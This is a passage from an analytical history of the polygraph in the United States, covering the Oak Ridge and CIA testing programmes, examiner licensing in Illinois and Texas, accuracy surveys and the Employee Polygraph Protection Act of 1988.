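### Oak Ridge, 1946 to 1953

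The government had a similar problem at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where two plants, Y-12 and K-25, processed uranium for nuclear weapons. A worker could carry material out, and the thefts were hard to detect. Army security officers considered searching people as they left, but that would have meant strip searches, so they hired Keeler instead.

*The Oak Ridge Polygraph Program 1946–1953* (Linehan, 1990) gives detailed results from the programme, which Linehan, a member of the American Polygraph Association, defends. Keeler and his assistant Russell Chatham began testing on February 17, 1946, with 690 employees of the building that handled the final product. Of these, 129 (18.7 percent) made what Linehan calls adverse admissions. Seventy-five admitted stealing tools and supplies, 22 admitted using aliases, and 11 admitted concealing spills of the product material. Nine admitted stealing some of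 that material, seven told of others who had, and five admitted revealing secret information to unauthorized people.

These figures count only admissions, so they don't show how many of the 129 had charts that pointed to deception, or how many of the other 561 were hiding something. Still, a security officer would understandably have been impressed that nine employees admitted stealing material from a nuclear weapons plant after the government had reportedly carried out full background investigations of all the employees.

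The prospect of a test also changed workers' behavior. One supervisor complained that his workers had returned so many stolen tools that his inventory no longer matched his stock. Those who returned tools before taking the test were responding to its reputation.

Some officials defended the polygraph on these grounds. *Continued and Extended Use of the Polygraph* (Sapirie, 1947), a secret memo from the head of an operations division, recommended it as "an added threat of discovery" for anyone diverting nuclear material, but only if a report from the Y-12 plant confirmed that it had reduced theft. The memo advised against using it merely to repeat the FBI's enquiries into employees' character and loyalty.

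The programme soon expanded. Chatham won a contract with the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the plants from the army. Chatham employed eleven examiners, who tested up to 100 people a day, some of them in specially fitted trucks. Employees who handled the final product took a test every three months. Alder says that the examiners tested all 18,000 of Oak Ridge's residents. They asked about thefts and leaks, but also "Are you in sympathy with Communism?" and "Do you intend to do damage to this project or the United States?" Investigators can check an answer about theft by looking for missing uranium, but they have no such check for an answer about intentions.

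The evidence for the wider programme was mostly opinion. Linehan repeats an estimate that "loose talk" about secrets fell by 50 to 70 percent. One security officer put the drop at 70 percent and gave the polygraph most of the credit, but acknowledged that the plant had also increased security education. In April 1951 interviewers asked some 60 employees what they thought of the tests, and only two showed resentment. A senior physicist compared passing to "a re-calibration so to speak." But supervisors had chosen which employees to interview, and those who expected to take another test had reason to sound cooperative.

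In 1952 the University of Tennessee surveyed about 1,700 people thought to have informed opinions on the polygraph, and half replied. Sixty-two percent of the respondents considered it highly valid for detecting deception, as did 63 percent of the psychologists and 83 percent of the examiners among them. The director of research at Chatham's firm suggested the survey, drafted the first questionnaire and helped choose the groups who received it, and the firm paid for copying and postage. A lawyer could have presented such figures as evidence of the general acceptance that the *Frye* judges had asked for.

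Respondents with more experience rated the polygraph more highly. One would expect this even if the polygraph didn't work, because examiners with long experience had seen many confessions and few of their own mistakes.

The Atomic Energy Commission ended the programme in April 1953, saying that it added only marginally to security. Advisers had earlier wanted further study of the polygraph's capabilities and limits before anyone considered using it throughout the Commission. Linehan disputes the decision. He cites a 1984 news report that 1,710 pounds of bomb-grade uranium had gone missing from Y-12 over three decades, and suggests that continued testing might have reduced the loss.

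He may be right, but he gives no figure for losses while the tests were running. Uranium can also go missing without being stolen, as it did when the eleven workers hid spills. The Commission's judgement is also hard to check, because Linehan quotes no measurements to support the word "marginal".

### The CIA adopts the test

The Central Intelligence Agency, founded in 1947, came to the opposite conclusion. Sullivan (2017), who worked there as an examiner for 31 years, describes in *CIA and the Polygraph* how the agency hired Cleve Backster, a former army interrogator, in late 1947. Police had used the polygraph mainly to investigate particular crimes, but Backster was to design a screening test covering contacts with foreign intelligence services, mishandled secrets, crime, drinking, drugs, communism and homosexuality.

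The agency began by testing volunteers as an experiment. In the first year, more than 100 employees lost their security clearances because of information from their tests. As word spread, fewer people volunteered. The agency later extended the test to applicants, who had less choice. By 1955, only six of about 20,000 applicants had refused. The pilot Francis Gary Powers, who took his first test in 1956 when he joined the U-2 spy plane programme, later wrote that he had many objections but kept them to himself because the test seemed to be a condition of the job.

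In 1951 officials also proposed using the polygraph to check the CIA's foreign agents. During the Korean War, the agency's new chief in Seoul ordered tests of agents returning from the North, and Sullivan says examiners discovered that the Chinese had taken over the operation. This success led the agency to test many more agents abroad. Sullivan doesn't explain how the agency confirmed the discovery, or whether the examiners relied on charts, admissions or both. He says the agency did no research on polygraph methods or equipment for the next two decades.

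In 1968 the head of the polygraph unit told Sullivan that no one had been refused a job or lost a clearance without admitting something disqualifying. If that was true, the agency never relied on a chart alone, and honest people who failed the test but had nothing to admit were safe. But an applicant who truthfully admitted to being homosexual could still be refused the job, even though the examiner had made no mistake about deception. Alder notes that in the same period officials used the lie detector to expose gay people throughout the civil service.

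### Explanations of the American attachment

Alder argues that the lie detector caught on in the United States most immediately because of the effort to reform the police. More broadly, he points to a habit of handing contentious social problems to methods that look scientific and impartial, and he also cites the IQ test as an example. He compares the lie detector to a placebo because it works largely to the extent that people believe in it. The comparison fits the difference between the confession rates of Keeler's followers and the Indiana police, but that difference doesn't show that the chart contains no information.

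Bunn puts more weight on newspapers, magazines and films. He calls lie detection "spectacular science", meaning that it depended on sensational publicity. Cartoonists and film-makers could show a machine that found lies by itself, with a light or a buzzer, whereas a real examiner had to make an informed guess from the charts. Bunn argues that promoters had to hide this human judgement to protect the machine's reputation for objectivity. Stories about the machine helped them. In 1932, for example, a Chicago couple married while attached to Northwestern's lie detector, and its operator announced that they really loved each other and gave them the chart.

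Bunn also asks why women appeared so often in this coverage when most criminal suspects were men. He argues that the press presented the female body as full of secrets that the machine could safely reveal. He supports this with psychoanalytic theory, which is difficult to test, but the newspaper stories are good evidence of how the press publicized the machine even if the theory is wrong.

In a review of Bunn's book *The Truth Machine*, Golan (2014) writes that Alder and Bunn both see American popular culture as central, but that Alder approaches it through the lives of the inventors while Bunn analyses it directly. Golan also objects that Bunn doesn't explain why a science developed in Europe was received most warmly in American popular culture. Alder's account of corrupt local police forces partly explains this. But neither police reform nor publicity fully explains why the CIA kept testing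 people after the Atomic Energy Commission had stopped.

In Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Lie Detector Tests Can't Be Trusted*, the historian John Baesler attributes the CIA's use of the polygraph to its "bureaucratic usefulness". The CIA was a new agency that had to recruit quickly at the height of the anti-communist scare, and the polygraph gave officials an apparently objective reason to turn someone away. The test also saved time. In December 1950, 39 percent of employees at the codebreaking agency that became the National Security Agency were still waiting for clearances. So from January 1951, the director let new staff who passed a polygraph test start classified work before their background checks were complete. Baesler found that CIA officials defended the test firmly to Congress but privately doubted the practice of sorting people by their results. In a 1973 internal history, the CIA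 admitted that a precise way of measuring someone's reliability "continued to be elusive."

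## Licensing and accrediting polygraph examiners

In the early 1960s, an American could buy a polygraph, or a device resembling one, and open a business testing other companies' staff. Most states required no qualifications. Moenssens complained that some of these operators used wholly inadequate instruments and that others had good instruments but could not read the charts. He blamed them for much of the polygraph's poor reputation among lawyers and judges.

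Established examiners wanted frauds out of the business. In 1957 their association, the American Academy of Polygraph Examiners, published principles on instruments, qualifications, test conditions and reports. But the association could discipline only its own members, and frauds did not have to join, whereas a state with a licensing law could punish anyone who practised without a licence. Illinois passed its licensing law on August 23, 1963, when only Kentucky and New Mexico had anything similar.

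### What Illinois required

The Illinois General Assembly's *Detection of Deception Examiners Act* (1963) required new examiners to meet rules on age, citizenship and character and to have a clean criminal record and a bachelor's degree. They also had to complete a six-month internship under a licensed examiner and pass an examination. Their instruments had to make a permanent record of the subject's breathing and of the heart and circulation at the same time. Marston's cuff and stethoscope would have failed this requirement, as would the device Father Summers used in *People v. Kenny*, which recorded only skin responses.

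These rules could do some good. A permanent chart lets someone else check the scoring. An examiner who can lose his livelihood has a reason not to bully people or invent results, and anyone he mistreats has somewhere to complain. These benefits don't depend on whether the polygraph can detect lies. Luis, the innocent employee at the garden centre, is safer with an examiner who could lose his licence than with a salesman who has just bought a machine.

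But Illinois did not require applicants to show how often their judgements were right. A degree shows only that an applicant finished college. An intern learns his supervisor's methods, but the supervisor knows his own accuracy mainly from confessions, which can make an examiner look perfect even if his charts are random. The intern may learn good manners and how to produce neat charts, but also adopt his supervisor's unfounded confidence.

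The examination came closest to a test of accuracy, because a committee was supposed to determine the applicant's competence in detecting deception. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation's *Licensure Examination* (2005) lists its subjects: law and standards of practice, psychology, physiology and anatomy, investigative techniques, history and instrumentation, writing questions, interpreting charts and a practical exercise in reading them. The pass mark is 75. The list doesn't include the obvious way to measure competence, which would be to have the applicant test a few dozen people, some of them lying, and count his mistakes.

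The practical exercise could measure accuracy if the charts came from people independently known to have lied or told the truth, but the regulation does not require that. If the correct answer is whatever experienced examiners see in the chart, a candidate passes by agreeing with them, which is evidence of reliability but not validity. A score of 75 therefore doesn't mean that the candidate would catch three out of four liars.

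### Moenssens's argument for the courts

Moenssens thought the new law might well force Illinois courts to reconsider polygraph evidence. He approvingly quoted a writer who said the instrument's validity "rests almost wholly upon the competency and integrity of the operator." If so, bad operators cause most wrong results, and a law that excludes those operators also removes the main reason for keeping polygraph results out of court.

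This would be a good argument about surgery, because other evidence shows that operations work when competent people perform them. Without such evidence, it fails. Suppose a state licensed water diviners, who claim to find underground water with a forked stick, and required a degree, six months with an established diviner, an approved stick, and an exam in geology and divining technique. The licensed diviners would probably be more honest than the unlicensed ones, and they might agree more often about where to dig. But the license wouldn't show that they found water more often than people who dug at random.

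Moenssens wrote that before a court admits the results of a new scientific test, a party must show that the test has widespread scientific recognition, that the conditions were adequate and that the examiner was competent. A licence helps show that the examiner was competent and, through the rules on instruments, that the conditions were adequate. It does not help show scientific recognition, for which Moenssens relied on accuracy figures.

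Moenssens took his main figure from Richard Arther, the president of a New York lie detection company. Arther studied 7,400 real cases over seven years and reported that the polygraph was right in 95 percent of them and inconclusive in just under 4 percent, with a possible error of at most 1 percent. Moenssens doesn't explain how Arther learned the truth in these cases. If Arther counted a verdict as correct until someone proved it wrong, his 1 percent includes only the mistakes that were discovered.

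Accuracy estimates also depend on how indefinite results are counted. In 1963 a Massachusetts court cited a 1942 estimate by Fred Inbau, a law professor, as putting accuracy at 75 to 80 percent. Moenssens replied that Inbau had found about 20 percent of results indefinite and fewer than 5 percent wrong. The correction is fair, but a test that gives no answer one time in five is less useful to an investigator than "95 percent" suggests. Moenssens also noted that examiners in criminal cases often turned away one subject in five as unsuitable. Accuracy figures from such work describe only the people whom examiners chose to test.

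He also asked whether the *Frye* rule required acceptance by doctors, psychiatrists, policemen, law professors or polygraph operators. He argued that experts lose their competence when they go into another person's field. On that view, the examiners' own opinion would count most, and a licensing law would give the court a list of their names. Knowing how to word a comparison question makes an examiner better at giving the test, but a physiologist who has never written one can still judge whether an experiment checked examiners' verdicts against the truth.

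Moenssens had a stronger case when he accused the courts of inconsistency. Some judges who rejected the polygraph had admitted the paraffin test for gunpowder residue, which crime experts at a 1963 Interpol seminar unanimously considered worthless. Judges also admitted polygraph results when both sides had agreed beforehand. These examples of courts accepting weak evidence are reasons to exclude the paraffin test and distrust such agreements, but they don't show that the polygraph works.

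Judges cared about examiners' competence. A few months before the Illinois law passed, the state's supreme court reversed the conviction in *People v. Zazzetta* because the trial court had admitted an examiner's reports although he was not available for cross-examination. The judges wrote that his expertise had a substantial bearing on the test's reliability, but they declined to take a position on the polygraph itself. A licence could have helped to establish his qualifications, but it would not have shown whether the polygraph works. Of the first three states to license examiners, only New Mexico later admitted polygraph results routinely, according to the count in *Frye's Backstory*, so licensing alone cannot have changed judges' minds.

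### The American Polygraph Association and its schools

Licensing spread unevenly. The American Polygraph Association's *State Licensing Boards & Associations* (2024) lists 21 states as requiring no licence, including California, Florida and New York. Indiana offers voluntary certification, and in Missouri only St. Louis County requires a licence. The association warns that the list may contain errors, and it still includes a Texas board that no longer licenses anyone. Since 1988, federal law has also required examiners who test private companies' staff to hold a licence in states that require one.

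Elsewhere a client has to judge an examiner by other credentials, the most prominent of which is membership of the American Polygraph Association. The association accredits schools, has a code of ethics and publishes a journal, *Polygraph*. Its *Polygraph Validity Research* says that well-informed departments, agencies and clients will insist on association members. This may be sound advice for choosing between examiners, but the association's members gain business if clients follow it.

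The training is fairly short. A school advertising in a 2016 publication of the American Polygraph Association offered a basic course in San Antonio from February to May for $4,795. Completing an accredited course was only one of the conditions of membership in the association. In a few months a student can learn to ask questions consistently and score charts by the rules, but only research can show whether those rules produce correct verdicts. In 2011 the association's president, Pamela Shaw, wrote that members might not have learned at their schools which methods had scientific support.

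### The 2011 accuracy survey

Shaw made this admission in her introduction to a survey meant to fix the problem. The National Research Council's 2003 review had prompted the association to act, and she described the reforms as necessary for the profession's survival and as "enlightened self-interest". In 2007, the association had adopted a rule that, from January 1, 2012, members must use techniques with published evidence of accuracy. A committee then looked for techniques that qualified.

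According to *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, a technique needs an average accuracy of at least 90 percent to qualify for producing evidence. The minimum is 86 percent for paired tests, in which examiners test two people who contradict each other, and 80 percent for investigations. In each case up to 20 percent of results may be inconclusive, and the accuracy figure excludes these. So if an examiner tests 100 suspects with a technique that barely qualifies for investigations, he should expect 20 inconclusive results, 64 correct verdicts and 16 wrong ones.

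The association was now comparing verdicts with the truth, which licensing laws had not done. The committee found 38 studies that met its conditions. They covered 3,723 examinations, 2,015 of people confirmed as deceptive and 1,708 of people confirmed as truthful. A total of 295 scorers produced 11,737 scores from these examinations, so many charts were counted more than once and there is less evidence than the number of scores suggests. Fourteen combinations of question format and scoring method qualified: five for evidence, five for paired tests and four for investigations.

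Gougler and colleagues disclose several weaknesses in this evidence. They accepted articles that *Polygraph* published before 2003, when it had no expert peer review. They also accepted studies in which the lead researcher had served as an examiner, a scorer or even an examinee, a practice that the association's current research rules forbid. One study relied entirely on confessions to establish who had lied, and it reported almost perfect accuracy, as the committee noted one would expect from this method.

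The committee acknowledged that field studies may overestimate accuracy, because investigators are more likely to confirm cases that the examiner got right. It still gave field and laboratory studies equal weight, partly because the National Research Council had found only small differences between their results. But laboratory results can also be misleading, so the two sets could be similar and both be wrong.

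The committee singled out two techniques whose reported accuracy was far higher than the others', and it warned that the supporting studies, which the developers had written, had more unresolved problems than the rest. The association could have publicized those high figures, so the committee was not simply promoting its members' products.

The committee was less detached towards techniques that lacked evidence. It contacted their developers and offered help to anyone who asked. This led to two new studies of a technique named after Cleve Backster, who had designed the CIA's screening test. Researchers also completed new studies of three other techniques. As a result, the survey included every technique in common use. Offering help was not improper, and the new studies could have produced unfavourable results. But all six committee members belonged to the association, and their colleagues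 would have had to give up familiar methods if the evidence had fallen short. The list would have been more convincing if it had come from outside researchers with access to the raw data and no stake in the results.

The survey also left out examinations in which researchers had made people tired or drunk, or had trained them to beat the test. This is sensible for measuring ordinary performance, but it means the accuracy figures don't apply to a trained spy, the person a security agency most wants to catch.

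As the survey neared completion, the association's board set a lower standard for screening tests, endorsing techniques whose accuracy is "significantly greater than chance." In a study of 1,000 people, half of them lying, a technique that was right 55 percent of the time would easily meet that standard, because luck alone would seldom produce such a result. An employer who hears that an examiner used an approved technique probably doesn't imagine 450 wrong verdicts in every 1,000. The techniques in use may be much more accurate than that, but the standard doesn't require them to be.

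Later research gives the examiners some support. Honts, a psychologist at Boise State University, and his colleagues pooled 138 datasets on the comparison question test and found an effect size of 0.69, counting inconclusive results. This number measures how closely verdicts follow the truth, not the percentage that are correct. They also found that results improved as examinees became more motivated, which weakens the objection that laboratory volunteers have too little to lose. But they deliberately used broad criteria for including studies, and combining datasets does not remove an error that the studies share. One of the team also worked for Converus, a company that sells lie detection tests, so the analysis was not wholly independent.

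Even perfect studies of a technique would not show how accurate a particular examiner is, because he might write poor questions or let his first impression of the examinee affect his scoring. Illinois checks individual examiners but does not measure their accuracy, and the association measured accuracy only for techniques. A state could license only people who use a well-tested technique and have shown they can use it accurately on examinees whose truthfulness the state knows.

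### Technical standards and federal training

Examiners can also point to ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards for products ranging from steel to playground surfaces. Its polygraph committee has standards on matters such as training, research and quality control. An examiner who follows them is more likely to do the same thing each time, but the results will be good only if the prescribed method works.

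Federal examiners train at the government's National Center for Credibility Assessment in South Carolina, which also inspects federal agencies' polygraph programmes. Its methods reach private examiners too. The American Polygraph Association's *Professional Licensing Resources* offers them the 2011 survey and the federal examiners' handbook, which the association's journal has printed.

Such inspections can catch missing consent forms, badly worded questions and careless arithmetic. A second examiner who rescores a chart without knowing the original verdict can also find places where the first saw what he expected to see. But both examiners use the same chart and rules, so if fear made an innocent applicant react strongly, both will probably fail her.

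### Texas ends its licence

Texas licensed examiners for decades, then stopped on September 1, 2021. State officials had been reviewing the Department of Licensing and Regulation, which oversaw many occupations, and wanted to drop licences the public didn't need.

The Texas Association of Polygraph Examiners (2020) voted unanimously to keep the licensing law and to have a body enforce it. Clayton Wood, the association's president, wrote to the reviewers that enforcement "keeps us honest" when examiners feel tempted to take a shortcut. He also wrote that examiners frequently broke a joint committee's voluntary guidelines for testing sex offenders on probation or parole, because nobody could punish violations. Wood had no reason to exaggerate his colleagues' misconduct, so his letter is good evidence that voluntary standards are a poor substitute for enforceable ones.

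Licensed professions often benefit from keeping competitors out, so a unanimous vote by licence-holders is weak evidence that the public benefits too. But Wood also offered to pay for the supervision. He replied "Raise our licensing fees" after officials told the association that the profession brought in too little revenue and had produced only one well-founded complaint that ended in a fine.

Wood took the single fine as a sign that examiners obeyed the law. He may have been right, but the lack of other fines is little evidence that their verdicts were correct. A person who was not asked for her consent can show that the form is missing, but an applicant wrongly judged deceptive would have to prove that she was telling the truth about, say, never having sold drugs, and usually she cannot. Wood also believed that competition gradually weeds out examiners who reach wrong verdicts. But police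 departments would first have to discover which verdicts were wrong, and they seldom can when screening recruits, just as Keeler's business clients seldom could.

The state police supported the examiners with figures. The director of the Texas Department of Public Safety (2020), Steven McCraw, wrote that Texas had about 262 licensed examiners, who gave tens of thousands of tests, and that many applicants for a licence could not pass the state's examinations:

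| Year | Combined pass rate |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 41.30% |
| 2018 | 52.83% |
| 2019 | 53.85% |

McCraw concluded that ending the licence would flood Texas with incompetent examiners. The low pass rates show that the examinations were more than a formality, and an applicant who can't score a chart should not be deciding who becomes a police officer. But the pass rates don't show whether the examinations kept out the people who would have made the most wrong calls. To find that out, Texas would have had to compare how often those who passed and those who failed reached wrong verdicts. An examination for a public register of AI auditors would need the same comparison.

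McCraw and Wood also stressed what police applicants disclose. Wood wrote that applicants had admitted molesting children, selling drugs and assaulting relatives. A police force should want to know these things, but such admissions are evidence of the test's utility, not its validity.

The House Research Organization's *Continuing TDLR and TCLR, modifying and eliminating certain licenses* (2021) summarises the legislature's debate. Supporters of the bill called the polygraph licence unnecessary for public health and safety and grouped it with a licence for coordinators of combat sports events. The same bill kept the state's licences for barbers and cosmetologists. Opponents replied that the police relied on examiners and that the state would lose the fees. In this summary, neither side mentioned how often examiners were right.

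The bill removed the licence but did not restrict polygraph tests, so Texans could still lose a job offer over a result. On the day it took effect, it also ended all pending complaint investigations and disciplinary proceedings against examiners, so anyone with an open complaint lost the chance of a state ruling. McCraw's prediction is now hard to check, because his count of examiners came from the licensing system that Texas abolished.

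### Illinois renews its law

Illinois, by contrast, has kept its licensing law by repeatedly postponing its expiry date. The Illinois General Assembly's *IL HB0806*, a bill introduced in 2021, proposed moving the date from January 1, 2022 to January 1, 2027, and the later date became law. The General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 3897* (2026) then moved it to January 1, 2032. Both houses had passed the bill by May 22, 2026, and Olsen Morris (2026) reported in *Illinois S.B. 3897 Signed* on September 1 that the governor had signed it. She was writing for landscape architects and does not mention polygraph examiners, but the amendment covers both professions.

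The governor had recommended the extension that spring. In his letter to the legislature, Pritzker (2026) wrote that competent professionals should give the test because it is invasive and its results can affect people's livelihoods and expose them to criminal consequences. He added that the law ensures that examiners are qualified to work on issues affecting "public and environmental health and safety", wording that seems to have been meant for another profession. His concern for the people tested is an equally sound reason to regulate examiners and to find out how often their verdicts are wrong, but he neither gave an error rate nor asked for one.

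## The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988

Licensing laws controlled who could give a polygraph test. In 1988 the United States Congress went further and barred most private employers from even asking for one, mainly because scientists had found almost no evidence that the test works for screening. But the law let federal, state and local governments keep using the polygraph to screen their own applicants and staff.

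### Polygraph tests at work in the 1980s

By the late 1980s American examiners were giving more than two million polygraph tests a year, according to *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), the report in which the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources recommended a ban. Of the tests given for private employers, about 70 percent were of job applicants, 15 percent were random tests of staff, and only 15 percent concerned a particular incident. These figures are rough. *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, had cited an estimate of over a million tests a year, with 300,000 of them for employers. Testing had probably grown, but nobody kept a count that would show by how much.

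The business that Keeler had started in the 1930s now served mainly banks and shops, which handle a lot of money and have high staff turnover. Employers said they needed the test to combat theft, which by one estimate cost American companies up to $10 billion a year. The Office of Technology Assessment described Belt and Holden's survey of 143 companies, a fifth of which used the polygraph. Those companies ranked efficiency first among their reasons for using it and moral considerations last. Companies were more likely to use the polygraph in states that licensed examiners. Perhaps a licence made the test look more respectable, though states with many examiners may also have had more reason to license them.

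Polygraph tests of job applicants were often hurried. Most examiners compared relevant questions only with neutral ones, and a session might last no more than 15 minutes. The lawyer F. Lee Bailey, a well-known advocate of the polygraph, told the Senate committee that such sessions did not deserve to be called polygraph tests and that a proper test would take several hours.

State laws offered uneven protection. Twelve states and the District of Columbia barred most private employers from requiring or requesting a test. Ten more barred them from requiring one but let them ask. Nine had no law, and the rest licensed examiners, regulated the tests or did both. Employers could often get around a ban. One man who applied for a sales job in Maryland, where employers could not require a test, refused to take one. The company told him it would assign him to a store in Virginia, where he would have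 to take one. He then took the test in Maryland from a Virginia examiner.

The Office of Technology Assessment described another way around these laws. Without mentioning the polygraph, an employer could tell an employee that he suspected her of theft and that she could keep her job if she found some way to prove her innocence.

### The review of 1983

The main scientific evidence for the ban came from a review that Congress had ordered because of a dispute over government testing. In late 1982 the Defense Department drafted rules that would let it use the polygraph to screen many more people with access to secrets. Until then only the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had used it widely for screening. On February 3, 1983, the House Committee on Government Operations asked the Office of Technology Assessment to examine the evidence for the test's validity.

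Five weeks later President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 84 (NSDD-84) to stop officials leaking classified information to the press. Agencies had to change their rules so that they could require employees to take a polygraph test in a leak investigation and penalise those who refused, but they were not to rely on the results alone. In October the administration announced that any agency could screen staff who had access to highly classified information. The directive came too late to have prompted the review, but it made the findings much more important.

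Earlier reviewers had put the polygraph's average accuracy at anything from 64 to 98 percent. The office looked for studies of the comparison question test that met minimum scientific standards, and found ten of real investigations and fourteen laboratory experiments. All were about specific incidents. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Conclusions*, the last chapter of the review, give these averages, with the lowest and highest results in brackets:

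| | Real investigations | Laboratory experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people judged deceptive | 86.3% (70.6–98.6) | 63.7% (35.4–100) |
| Innocent people judged truthful | 76% (12.5–94.1) | 57.9% (32–91) |
| Innocent people judged deceptive | 19.1% (0–75) | 14.1% (2–50.7) |
| Guilty people judged truthful | 10.2% (0–29.4) | 10.4% (0–28.7) |

The remaining results were inconclusive. They made up about a quarter of the laboratory results but less than 5 percent of those from real investigations. Without them, the two sets of averages are much closer. Examiners correctly classified about 89 percent of guilty people in real investigations and 86 percent in the laboratory, and about 80 percent of innocent people in both.

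The ranges are more worrying than the averages. In one study examiners correctly cleared only one innocent person in eight. In the studies of real investigations, researchers had often chosen cases selectively, and some had used confessions to establish guilt. These same weaknesses had made Keeler's records misleading. The office would not give a single figure for the polygraph's accuracy, but it concluded that in criminal investigations the test detects deception better than chance, "but with error rates that could be considered significant."

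The office found even less support for screening. The intelligence agencies cited three studies, none of which showed that screening worked. One showed only that examiners agreed with one another about applicants' charts. In another, an experiment with students, the test caught 75 percent of the deceptive answers, but the questions had nothing to do with national security. In the third, a 1980 survey, an intelligence committee called the polygraph the most productive method of background investigation but measured only its utility. The Defense Department had one study of its own, which the office thought raised more questions than it answered.

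Leakers are also rare, so even an accurate test would fail far more innocent employees than guilty ones. If one employee in 1,000 is leaking secrets and the test is right 95 percent of the time, the leaker will probably fail, but so will about 50 innocent colleagues. Even at 99 percent accuracy, about ten innocent people fail for every leaker caught. The office noted that these calculations were hypothetical and that an agency's later checks might correct some of the mistakes.

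### The argument over a ban

Members of Congress had worried about the polygraph since the 1960s, at first mainly about the government's own use of it. In 1976 the House Committee on Government Operations recommended that federal agencies stop using it for any purpose. Between 1973 and 1988 members introduced almost 50 bills to ban or restrict testing at work. In November 1987 the House voted 254 to 158 for a bill to ban testing by private employers, with exemptions for two industries.

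The bill from Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Orrin Hatch, a Republican, distinguished between kinds of test rather than between industries. It banned screening tests because the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources found no credible evidence for them, and it allowed specific-incident tests under strict conditions because there was some credible evidence for those. Associations of bankers, restaurants, railroads and retailers had opposed the House bill, but this distinction persuaded them to support the Senate one.

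The committee found two of the business arguments plausible: that the threat of a test deterred theft, and that a test let an innocent employee clear herself. It said its bill preserved both benefits because an employer could still request a test after a loss, but this is only partly true. A worker who expects a test only when her employer suspects her has less to fear than one who may be tested at any time. And an innocent worker who takes a test to clear herself may fail it, as about one in five did in the studies of real investigations.

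Employers had less support for their claim that they needed screening to control theft. The committee had seen no evidence that companies lost more to dishonest staff in states that banned the test. That doesn't prove the test fails to deter theft, since nobody seems to have compared similar companies in different states. But employers were asking to test more than a million people a year, so it was reasonable to expect them to show some benefit.

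Unions and civil liberties groups supported the Senate bill. The Office of Technology Assessment had collected critics' objections, including that examiners asked applicants about union activity, sexual preferences and family problems, and asked staff whether they meant to stay in the job and what their colleagues were doing. Critics also feared that an employer could use a failed test to hide racial or sexual discrimination. Union contracts protected some workers. William Wynn, president of the United Food and Commercial Workers, said that 90 percent of his union's contracts prohibited polygraph tests. But union contracts did not always protect applicants. The Teamsters' national freight agreement, for example, banned polygraph tests for employees but allowed them for applicants.

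Workers did not always object. In one study, 96 percent of applicants were willing to take the test and 86 percent thought it fair. But the researchers asked them immediately after their tests, when they may have thought their answers could still affect whether they were hired.

The American Medical Association told the committee that the polygraph was only somewhat better than chance at telling honest from deceptive people. Another witness calculated that it labeled at least 400,000 honest workers as deceptive every year. The committee estimated the ban would save between 100,000 and 300,000 people a year from being wrongly denied work. These estimates must be partly guesswork, since employers seldom learned whom they had wrongly turned away.

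The committee also overstated its case when it wrote that the errors of the comparison question test are "almost always" false positives. In the 1983 review, about one guilty person in ten passed. Employers could have used that finding against the ban's supporters, but it is also evidence against the test's accuracy.

The committee approved the bill by 13 votes to 3. Two of the opponents, Dan Quayle and Strom Thurmond, explained their votes without defending the polygraph's accuracy, and Quayle said he did not believe in it. He objected to federal interference in hiring and asked where it would end, since employers also rejected people because of personality tests, psychologists' opinions and first impressions. Thurmond thought the Constitution left the matter to the states. His argument about who should make the law is serious, but the case of the man who applied for a job in Maryland shows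 that a state could do little on its own when the next store was across the state line.

### What employers may no longer do

The U.S. Employee Polygraph Protection Act became law on June 27, 1988, and took effect six months later. It forbids private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie detector test, asking about the results of an earlier one, or punishing anyone for refusing. The ban covers polygraphs, voice stress devices and any similar "mechanical or electrical" device used to judge a person's honesty.

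The Labor Department can fine an employer up to $10,000. Applicants and employees can also sue within three years for a job, reinstatement or lost pay. They cannot sign these rights away, except to settle a case, and stricter state laws remain in force.

Under these rules, an applicant needs to show only that the employer asked her to take the test, because asking was itself illegal. She does not have to prove that she told the truth.

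But Congress did not follow the Senate committee's principle of judging each kind of test by the evidence for it. The Act lets security firms use a polygraph to screen applicants who would guard places such as power stations, water supplies and public transport, or protect money and confidential information. Companies that make, distribute or dispense controlled drugs may test applicants who would have direct access to them. They may also test current staff when investigating a loss of drugs, and need only show that the employee had access.

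A dishonest guard at a nuclear power station can do more harm than a dishonest shop assistant. That is a reason to check guards more carefully, but it doesn't make a screening test any better at finding dishonest ones. Quayle had asked why the bill treated the polygraph as reliable for defence contractors but not for drug wholesalers. Congress added the drug wholesalers to the exemptions, but didn't explain why the polygraph would be more reliable in exempt industries than in others.

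### Investigating a loss

Any other private employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph test only while investigating a specific loss or injury to the business. The employee must have had access to the property, and the employer must have a reasonable suspicion that the employee was involved. Before the test, the employer must give the employee a signed statement describing the loss, the employee's access and the grounds for suspicion.

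Under this law, the owner of the garden centre could not test all four employees just because they had keys. He would also need a reason to suspect each person he tested. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources wanted that suspicion to have an observable factual basis, but it was willing to count an employee's demeanour. This puts Luis at a disadvantage, because he dreads questions about theft and may look guilty when the owner first mentions the missing money.

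Suppose the owner asks Luis to take the test and he fails. The owner may not fire him over the result without additional supporting evidence. However, the Act allows the evidence that justified asking for the test to count as that support. Luis's key and his nervousness might therefore be enough to fire him once he has failed or refused the test. This loophole weakens what looks like the strongest protection in the law.

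The other protections are stronger. Luis can consult a lawyer before each phase of the test and stop at any time. The examiner must show him the relevant questions in writing beforehand and may not ask about religion, race, politics, sex or unions. The examiner may not test Luis if a doctor has given sufficient written evidence of a condition that could distort the results. Before taking any action against Luis, the owner must interview him again and give him the examiner's written opinion, the questions and the charts.

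Congress also tried to stop examiners from rushing tests. A session must last at least 90 minutes, and an examiner may complete no more than five in a day. Chatham's examiners at Oak Ridge had tested up to about nine people a day. The examiner must base his opinion only on the charts and may not recommend whether the employer should keep the person. Earlier impressions of Luis are therefore not supposed to count, though they may still affect how the examiner asks the questions.

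The Senate bill would have required examiners to complete an approved course and a six-month internship. The final Act requires only that they carry $50,000 of insurance or an equivalent bond, and hold a licence in states that require one. It does not require the examiner to show how often he is right, or to tell Luis how often innocent people fail.

The Act also does not prevent an examiner from obtaining a confession. The examiner must warn the employee in writing that anything she says during the test may count as supporting evidence. The owner of the garden centre could therefore still use a confession like Dana's.

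### Why governments could go on testing

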